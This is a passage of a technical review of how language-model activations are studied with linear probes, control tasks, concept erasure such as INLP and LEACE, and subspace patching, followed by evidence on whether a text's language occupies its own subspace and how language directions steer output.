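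Small subspaces, though, can miss a shared direction that is not among the largest. In a simulated example by Feng and colleagues, two datasets shared one component, and about 80% of it lay in the third principal component of one dataset, so an analysis that kept only two components missed it. They recommend trying several cut-offs. For Llama, that would mean repeating the comparison at, say, 100, 400 and 1,000 dimensions, with random subspaces of the same size as a baseline each time.

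## What can probing, erasure and patching each establish?

tailcalled looked for subspaces without deciding in advance what they should encode. Most other work starts from a labelled property, such as part of speech or language, and looks for the directions that carry it. Probing tests whether the property can be read from a subspace, erasure whether the subspace contains all of it (as far as linear classifiers can tell), and patching whether changing the subspace changes the output as expected. Even a successful patch doesn't prove that the model relies on the subspace when nobody is interfering with it.

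### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a matrix A, adds a constant vector b, and picks the label with the highest score in Ah + b. Researchers train A and b on labelled activations, leaving the model unchanged, and measure accuracy on new text. High accuracy may mean that the activations represent the labelled property, or that the probe learned the task from simpler information. For example, a part-of-speech probe could identify each word and memorise that "dog" is usually a noun.

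Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the 45 real part-of-speech tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe must memorise each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

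On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so the added power greatly improved memorisation but barely improved accuracy on real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

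Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 points, mostly because it did worse on the random tags. Word identity is probably harder to read from that layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

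A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when patched in. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen-2.5-7B. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

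A topic probe could classify text by identifying particular documents or websites instead of their topics. A control for this would assign each document or website a random topic label. The test set should contain only documents that were not used to train the probe.

### Erasing a property

Erasure removes directions until no linear probe can find the property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

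1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. The rows of its weight matrix are the directions it reads.

2. Project those directions out of every activation, so that the classifier gives all of them the same scores.

3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

One round of erasure is often not enough, because a classifier need not use every direction in which the classes differ. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for cooking texts and (−2, −1) for legal texts, and the first classifier uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the next classifier can use the second.

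Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) hides a property only from linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on a set of word vectors to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

In the cooking and law example, projecting out the direction between the two averages, (2, 1)/√5, would have worked in a single round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that a linear classifier can predict the labels no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The means of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions,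 so removing k − 1 is enough. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

LEACE also makes the smallest possible change, in mean squared distance, of any linear map plus a constant that equalises the class means. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W whitens the data, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance, and W⁺ undoes this. Q projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the labels. LEACE centres and whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the activation.

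Suppose activations have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and the classes differ only in the mean of the first. Projecting out the first coordinate sets it to 0, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to half of the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of it, and the mean squared change is 0.75. Both methods equalise the class means, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be linearly predicted from the second.

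*MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the same as LEACE when the data have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The residual stream is far from meeting these conditions, since one direction can hold most of its variance. Projecting out a direction will therefore usually do more damage than erasure requires.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover AUROC or accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. For accuracy, suppose legal texts always score 0 along some direction, while a quarter of cooking texts score 3 and the rest score −1. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from this score. But if the two topics are equally common, a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of texts correctly.

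The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not necessarily to each subset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be hidden across all professions but still readable among nurses alone. Similarly, a projection that hides a text's language across all topics might leave it readable within legal texts.

### Frozen and retrained probes

After an erasure, researchers can classify the erased activations with either a *frozen* probe, which was trained on the original activations, or a *retrained* probe, which is trained on the erased ones.

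In the earlier example, the model stores X in two coordinates. If we delete the first, a frozen probe that reads only that coordinate does no better than guessing, but a probe retrained after the deletion can use the second coordinate and scores 100%.

If a frozen probe fails after erasure, this shows only that the probe relied on something the erasure changed. INLP is designed to make its own classifiers fail, so their failure is not evidence that the information is gone. A frozen probe can also fail because erasure removes an offset that all the activations share. If every activation has a value near 10 along the removed direction, and the probe gives that direction a weight of 1, erasure lowers every score by about 10 and may push all the texts into one class.

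If a retrained probe fails, that is much better evidence that the information is gone, although a non-linear probe or one trained on more data might still detect it. If a retrained probe succeeds, the subspace was incomplete. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of probe on language subspaces, and the retrained probes still identified the language almost perfectly.

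### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the model's activations and checking how the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove grammatical and other properties from the final layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

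| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
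| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing coarse part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because erasing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which destroys almost everything whichever dimensions are chosen.

A model may not use information that a probe can detect in its activations. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, a probe identified phrase starts in BERT with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, but erasing this information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers, and in these tests it could also see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with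 0.4 for removing random directions, so phrase boundaries may play a small role.

INLP may also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed much other information.

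The choice of erasure method can change where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on each layer of BERT with two erasure methods. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE method had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed about 20 times as many dimensions.

Later layers can also recompute a property that has been erased at only one layer. *LEACE* therefore introduces *concept scrubbing*, which erases the property at every layer, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Scrubbing with an older method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24,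 which would have made part of speech look more than twice as important.

### Patching a subspace

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it. For an activation h, an activation h_source from another text, and a subspace with projector P, the patched activation is

h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

Patching replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from the source and leaves the rest unchanged. If P keeps only the first coordinate, patching from (5, 2) into (1, 7) gives (5, 7). The model then runs its remaining layers on the patched activation h′. Patching is a more specific test than erasure because many kinds of damage can make a model's answer wrong, but few will change it to the answer that fits the source.

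*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had suggested that the model encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, then attends to the other position. If a subspace holds this information, patching it from a sentence that lists the two names in the opposite order should make "John" a more likely completion than "Mary".

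*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which searches for a subspace where patching produces a predicted output. DAS rotates the activation space and treats the first few rotated coordinates as the subspace. It patches that subspace between many pairs of texts and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted outputs more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Researchers then measure *interchange accuracy*, which is how often patching gives the predicted output on new pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to also learn the size of the subspace.

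A subspace can score perfectly in distributed alignment search (DAS) and still be mislabelled. *Finding Alignments* reports a subspace that perfectly matched a relation between the meanings of two words, but the representation turned out to consist of parts that encoded the identity of each word. DAS also searches for a subspace that produces the same effect researchers later cite as evidence.

### The interpretability illusion

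Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the property, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but changing it would affect a later layer. The source activation is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0).

Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which has no effect because nothing reads that coordinate. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0. Patching both at once gives (1, 0) again. Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the target is (2, 0), and the part of this along v is (1, 1), so

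h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, which changes the later layer's output. The patch used a difference in the first coordinate, which no later layer uses, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that v encodes the property and that the model uses it, although this part of the model normally has no effect on the answer. If v makes an angle α with the first coordinate, the change in the second is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

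DAS searches for directions with large effects, so it can find directions like v. Makelov and colleagues ran it on the hidden units of a GPT-2 Small feed-forward layer that was not thought to take part in the naming task. Patching along the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching all the hidden units slightly increased that preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. DAS could find an effective direction even when the layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

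Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this. They usually have four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, so their output weights must map a subspace with at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream instead, because everything that earlier layers computed at a token must pass through it. Patching along a direction that DAS found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reversed it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant attention heads, the reduction was still 127.5%. Replacing the entire activation reduced the preference by 123.6%.

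### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information across many units. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both papers.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test Makelov and colleagues used would also reject a good direction. They give an example in which an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third coordinate carries the signal. But the part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this keeps only 20% of the effect.

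This calculation is misleading because (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, which shrinks the patch. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect, so patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the correct output, 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. Their example still shows a weakness in the test. The illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives the same vector after the same steps, so the test can't distinguish the two, because the output weights in the example read only one direction, whereas those in GPT-2 read hundreds.

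The reply is more persuasive about the experiments. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 reversed the model's preference on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of the model carry the signal, so we should not expect changing one of them to reverse many answers. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and never tested it on other facts, so each direction may only force one particular answer.

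Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, and they now mostly dispute what this means. The change shows that the model can respond to the direction, but a claim about topic-specific subspaces needs evidence that the model does so in ordinary text, which the patch does not provide.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, produced activations outside the model's usual range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but not if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Adding a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering interchange accuracy. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

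Another check compares the patch with one that replaces the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that searching for large effects can produce subspaces with a larger effect than the whole activation, and notes that this is true even of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The check isn't sufficient, because in the three-coordinate example patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation.

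A search can also avoid rewarding large effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* instead chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible. In the two-coordinate example, the values along v and perpendicular to v are always equal before patching, so this method would reject the split.

Patching one place at a time can miss interactions between places. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested for a predicted interaction in GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction's mean-square effect was more than ten times as large when both places were patched together as when each was patched alone. A study of shared and topic-specific subspaces should therefore patch them together as well as separately.

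### Controls for a subspace claim

The most common control is to remove a random subspace of the same size, to rule out the possibility that the damage came only from the number of dimensions removed. But on average, a random subspace with r of the H dimensions captures only r/H of an activation's squared length, or energy. Punglia and colleagues found that a 100-dimensional language subspace in Qwen2.5-7B captured 74.0% of the energy in the differences between translations, while a random one captured 2.8%. Removing a random subspace changes the activation so little that it will nearly always look harmless. The same objection applies to *LEACE*, where the random subspaces had 17 of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 dimensions and so captured about 0.4% of the energy.

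An equal-energy control rules out that any change as large as the erasure would have the same effect. Researchers can move each activation as far as the erasure does, but in a random direction. They can also remove more random dimensions, but Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random subspace would need about 2,650 of them to capture 74% of the energy. A random subspace therefore can't match the language subspace in both number of dimensions and energy.

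PCA directions fitted without labels come closer to matching both, so comparing against them can rule out the possibility that any high-variance directions would have done just as well. In one of the four models that Punglia and colleagues studied, ten unlabelled directions captured 26.5% of the translation differences at the layer they compared, while a subspace built from the average activation for each language captured 24.0%. The labelled subspace may still contain language information, but this result is not specific to language.

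Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure shows what the method would find if the labels were unrelated to the activations. This control matters because a linear probe can fit even random labels when activations have many dimensions. Llama-3-8B's have 4,096, so a probe can perfectly fit any two-way labelling of up to 4,097 activations, unless they lie in a special arrangement, such as three on one line. For topic, researchers should shuffle the labels of whole documents, because tokens from the same document resemble one another and shuffling their labels separately would make the control too easy to beat.

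The last control rotates the directions at random but keeps the spectrum, which is the amount of variance along each direction. It helps when comparing two topics, whose activations can seem to overlap only because each has most of its variance in a few directions. Suppose each topic's activations lie in the same plane, with a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. The trace of the product of the two covariance matrices is 82 if the topics' high-variance directions line up perfectly and 18 if they are at right angles. Random rotations give 50 on average, so a score of 50 is no evidence that the topics share anything.

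In a real model, rotating across the whole space would move most of the variance into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so almost any two sets of English texts would score above the control. A stricter control rotates only within the directions that hold most of the variance for all texts combined.

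## Is the language of a text kept in its own subspace?

The language of a text is only partly kept in its own subspace. Texts in different languages vary along much the same directions, but each language has its own average activation, and moving activations from one average towards another can change the language a model writes in. A few directions therefore account for much of the difference between languages, but not all of it, since linear probes can still identify the language after researchers project those directions out.

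Language is a good property to test because every text has a clear label, and translations let researchers change the language while keeping the subject the same.

### Shared directions, different averages

Early evidence for this pattern comes from XLM-R, a model that predicts hidden words in 100 languages. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, collected about 262,000 token activations in each of 88 languages. For each language, they calculated the average activation and used SVD to find the directions along which activations vary most around it. The resulting subspaces had a median of 335 dimensions in a 768-dimensional activation space.

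They then projected text in one language, A, onto various subspaces and measured how much worse the model predicted it. Projecting onto A's own subspace did little damage, while projecting onto the subspace of another language, B, centred on B's average, did a lot. When they kept B's directions but used A's average, the damage in the middle layers was only moderately worse than with A's own subspace. The two languages therefore use similar directions, and much of the damage came from using the wrong average. The similarity is far beyond chance, since two random subspaces of this size would share only about 146 dimensions. Ignoring the averages, two languages' subspaces in layers 6 to 11 were typically closer to each other than a subspace is to a copy of itself rotated by five degrees.

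Some of the structure that languages share in the activations is unrelated to meaning. For example, as token position changes, the activations trace curves and spirals that look the same in every language, often along high-variance directions.

Chang and colleagues tested the averages by adding the difference between language B's average activation and language A's to the activations of text in A. Combined with a projection onto B's subspace, this raised the share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the share from A's from 75% to 21%. The directions between averages that best separated the languages at layer 8 also placed them in nearly the same arrangement from layer 5 to layer 9, with related languages close together.

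This resembles a single subspace in which the kind of text determines where the activations fall. However, the texts came from the web and were not translations of one another. Web pages in different languages cover different subjects, so Chang and colleagues warn that the directions between the languages' average activations probably encode topic as well as language.

### Building a language subspace

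Most later work builds its language subspace from these averages. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, give a method with three steps:

1. Average the activations for each of L languages, which gives L points.

2. Subtract the average of these points and apply SVD to the remainders. Keep the top r directions, which form the language subspace.

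3. Replace the average with a shared part that is perpendicular to the language subspace, and recompute the directions.

Suppose the averages for English, French and German are (4, 3, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). Their overall average is (4, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1). SVD finds two directions, the second and third coordinates, with squared singular values of 6 and 2. The overall average has a nonzero second coordinate, so the last step replaces it with (4, 0, 0). Projecting out both directions moves all three language averages to (4, 0, 0). Projecting out only the stronger one leaves (4, 0, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1), so the three languages still differ in the third coordinate.

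(The algorithm as Xie and colleagues print it divides the sum of the averages by the number of dimensions instead of the number of languages. This is probably a misprint, and anyone implementing the method should divide by L.)

A language subspace built from the differences between the average activations of L languages has at most L − 1 dimensions, so its size depends on how many languages the researchers include. In *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021) studied two models, one covering 104 languages and the other 100. After about the first 100 directions, further ones identified the language no better than random directions did. They took this as a sign that about 100 dimensions hold all the language-specific information. But they also prove that their two methods can find at most L − 1 and L + 1 directions for L languages,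 so the methods would give a figure near 100 even if the model stored language-specific information in more dimensions.

With 11 languages, the limit is ten directions, far too few for tailcalled's overlap test to detect. If all texts used the same ten directions, the expected overlap of 1,677 dimensions would increase by only 1.3.

Removing a mean-based subspace seems to leave most of the meaning intact. Xie and colleagues estimated one from 10,000 web sentences per language and projected it out of XLM-R's sentence representations. This raised the accuracy of matching sentences in 36 languages to their English translations by nearest representation from 57.7% to 65.1%. Subtracting each language's average also makes the averages equal, but it raised accuracy only to 61.1%. The projection must therefore also have removed differences between sentences of the same language that interfered with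 matching. Some of these differences may be grammatical, because languages with similar syntax lay close together in the removed subspace.

Punglia and colleagues compare the mean-based method with their own, DiffPCA. For each maths problem, they subtract the average activation over all its translations from the activation for each translation, and scale the differences to length one. They then apply PCA to find directions along which the activations of individual problems repeatedly move when the language changes. DiffPCA can return more than L − 1 directions. The researchers fit both kinds of subspace to 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and ten machine translations, so the subject matter is the same in every language.

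### How much of the language do these subspaces hold?

Punglia and colleagues measured how much of the change from one language to another falls inside each subspace. They subtracted a problem's activation in one language from its activation in another, then calculated the share of the difference's squared length that lay inside the subspace. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on MGSM, a separate set of 250 grade-school maths problems in the same 11 languages.

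The directions captured the least between the middle and two-thirds of the way through each model. There, ten mean-based directions captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the translation differences, and ten DiffPCA directions captured 29.6% to 46.2%. Ten random directions would capture about 0.3%, so both methods find real structure, but they miss more than half of the difference. Some of the rest is not about language itself, because translating a problem also changes its wording and how it splits into tokens, in ways that vary from problem to problem.

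The unlabelled PCA directions described earlier do nearly as well. They beat the mean-based subspace in two of the four models, R1-Distill and GLM-Z1, capturing 34.6% against 32.8% in the latter. DiffPCA beat the PCA directions in all four models. A language subspace therefore overlaps heavily with the directions along which activations vary most.

Neither subspace contains all the information about a problem's language. After Punglia and colleagues projected out either one, retrained probes still identified which of the 11 languages a problem was in at least 99.7% of the time, even with 100 DiffPCA directions removed. Frozen probes fell to between 24% and 36% accuracy in three models when the ten mean-based directions were removed, but removing the unlabelled PCA directions lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

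The theorem in *LEACE* implies that removing the differences between the languages' average activations should defeat any linear probe on the same data. With 11 languages, ten mean-based directions cover those differences. The retrained probes could still detect the language, which must be because Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspace to MATH but trained and tested the probes on MGSM. The MGSM averages must still differ along directions that the MATH averages did not reveal. Ten directions fitted to the MGSM activations could hide the language from linear probes on that data, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small language subspace for any one dataset. It shows that a subspace estimated from machine-translated competition problems does not contain all the language information in professionally translated school problems, although both are maths.

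### Steering with a language direction

An incomplete subspace can still affect what the model does. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested a single direction per language pair in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav applied PCA to activations from parallel sentences and chose the component, among the top 150, that best separated the two languages. Srivastav then added a multiple of this direction to the activations as the model generated text.

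In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, while a random change of the same size made 2.7% Chinese. Steering the other way cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for the random change. This is strong evidence that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. But these runs moved activations five times the average distance between the two languages, possibly well outside their usual range. A Spanish-to-Chinese test is more convincing here because moving activations by exactly the average distance at layer 20 switched the output completely.

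Removing the direction had much less effect. When it was removed in the early and middle layers, a prompt that normally gave 89% Chinese characters still gave about 89%. Only removal at the last layer cut the figure to 17.6%. The model can respond to this direction, but it evidently has other ways to represent the language.

Srivastav found that steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. Over all the layers and strengths tested, 35% to 83% of outputs were in the intended language without much repetition when steering towards English, compared with 7% to 29% when steering away from it. Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent imbalance. English therefore seems to act as a default in these models.

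Besides averages and PCA, language directions can come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. *LangFIR* (2026) uses them to find a small number of features for each language, mostly in later layers, and steers with these features in 12 languages. It needs no translations, because it filters out features that are also active on sequences of random tokens.

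### Does removing language improve reasoning?

If language and reasoning occupy different subspaces, removing the language part might help a model reason in languages it knows less well. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested this on ten models. They estimated a mean-based subspace from the translated MATH problems and changed the activations of each prompt to

h′ = h − λPh

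where P is the projector onto the language subspace. In the middle layers λ was between 0 and 0.4, which removes part of the language component. In the upper layers it was between −0.4 and 0, which amplifies that component so that the model still answers in the right language.

All ten models became more accurate on MGSM, by 0.48 to 3.50 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, or 26 more correct answers out of 2,750. It also answered in the language of the question 84.44% of the time, up from 79.75%. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose more than its MGSM score, from 68.13% to 74.00%.

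The consistency across models is encouraging, but some of the improvement may come from how Zhao and colleagues chose λ, which was by grid search. According to Punglia and colleagues, the released code sets separate values for each language, and none of them leaves the model unchanged. If the search used the same 250 problems per language as the final scores, some gain would appear by chance, since each problem is worth 0.4 points in its language.

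A more basic problem is that removing the language component may improve accuracy simply because the model switches to English. When Zhao and colleagues removed more of the component, accuracy rose but the models increasingly answered in English. In QwQ-32B, accuracy on Thai problems rose by more than ten points, while the share answered in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%.

Punglia and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a full success only if it was both correct and in the language of the question. They tried 37 combinations of subspace, size, strength and removal formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same settings for every language:

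| Change to the model | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten mean-based directions (most correct answers) | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One mean-based direction (most full successes) | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The change that gave the most correct answers also put almost a fifth of the answers in the wrong language, so full successes fell by 8.8 points. Reducing only the strongest mean-based direction in the middle layers and amplifying it in the upper ones raised full successes by 1.6 points over the unchanged model. This suggests that a narrow change can avoid the harm a broad one does and improve results. But Punglia and colleagues picked the best of 37 settings on the same problems they used to score it, and only three settings beat the unchanged model on this measure, so the result needs to be tested on new problems.

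The 512-token limit on answers may also have affected the scores. In Telugu, 79% of the unchanged model's answers reached it. An English answer usually needs fewer tokens, so switching to English may have let the model finish more of its solutions.

As Punglia and colleagues point out, their results don't overturn those of Zhao and colleagues, who tuned λ for each language and took the language of the answer into account. There was also much more room for improvement in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where the unchanged Qwen2.5-7B answered in the right language about 80% of the time, compared with almost always in the later tests.

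Punglia and colleagues also found that changing the prompt can raise accuracy without editing the activations. They left each problem in its original language but replaced the eight worked examples and the answer cue with English or Chinese versions. Across the nine other languages, the English versions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.78 points and the Chinese ones by 3.42, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points respectively. A switch of language could therefore plausibly explain accuracy gains of a point or two, although the Chinese versions slightly lowered the accuracy of GLM-Z1 and of Qwen3 in its thinking mode.

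A model can benefit from English examples and still answer in the requested language. When the prompt for GLM-Z1 combined English examples with an instruction to answer in the language of the problem, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6% and 97% of the answers were in the right language. It is unclear whether this improvement is reliable. Of two runs with different random seeds, one had a full-success rate about two points higher than the original prompt's, and the other had a rate almost two points lower.

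Amplifying language in the upper layers may also fail to restore content lost through an earlier change. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed activations in the intermediate layers of InternVL3.5-14B, a model that describes images. They moved the activations from the average for Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese towards the average for English. A shift of just 0.3% of the activation's length made the model write every description in English. Reversing the shift in the upper layers brought back the original language in 70% to 100% of the descriptions, but they then mentioned only 8% of the annotated objects in the images, compared with 52% before the reversal. Zhao and colleagues used a different operation and text-only models, so their method may not have this problem.

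### Concepts that don't depend on language

If language has directions of its own, the rest of the activation might represent concepts in a way that works for every language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by patching, copying the whole activation at the last token of one translation prompt into another. The first prompt might ask Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the second to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese.

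The result depended on the layer. Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and after that "book" in Italian. Llama therefore selects the output language before it retrieves the concept, at least at this token. However, Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work that found the reverse order when models recall facts.

To test whether the model stores a separate version of each concept for each language, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from prompts in five input languages and patched the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own incompatible version, the average should have been a confused mixture. Instead, the model became more likely to produce the Chinese word for "book" than when they patched in an activation from a single prompt. Averaging over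 several prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the improvement came from combining languages, not just from reducing noise. Six other models, including Llama-3-8B, gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the models can use the same representation of a concept whatever language the concept is expressed in. It doesn't establish that concepts and languages occupy perpendicular subspaces. Dumas and colleagues describe such a split, in which an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, but averaging would work just as well if the two parts overlapped. They also used simple, mostly picturable words and did not test concepts specific to one language.

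A shared representation also need not be an English one. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) identified the language of the same intermediate activations in two ways. They decoded the activations into words with the model's output matrix, and they compared the activations with clusters of activations from known languages. For Llama-3.1, the decoded words were often English at layers where the activation was already closest to the cluster for the task's language. Claims that a model "thinks in English" therefore depend partly on which method the researchers used.

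Another way to test whether languages share concepts is to find a concept's direction in one language and move it to another. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, compared two methods of doing this for concepts such as male versus female and country versus capital. The simpler method finds the rotation that best aligns the two languages' representations and applies it to the concept's direction. The second is based on a theory that concepts have a simpler geometry after rescaling by the covariance of the output matrix. It rescales the first language's space, rotates it, and undoes the scaling with the second language's covariance. The score is the cosine between the transported direction and the one estimated directly in the second language.

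A control test kept the amounts of variance in each covariance matrix but replaced its directions with random ones. Over 17 models and four language pairs, rescaling with the real covariance beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and rescaling with the randomised one did so in 51.0%. The average improvements in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010. The real directions gave no detectable advantage (p = 0.95), and rescaling of either kind hardly helped. This counts against one theory of how to align languages, but not against shared concepts, because the plain rotation they were compared with also assumes that the languages have a common structure.

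## How is grammar encoded, and is it kept apart from meaning?

Some grammatical properties sit in small subspaces that models use, and the best evidence for this concerns grammatical number. Researchers can also partly separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning. There is much weaker evidence that grammar and meaning lie in different bands of directions that can be located in advance.

### Syntax trees

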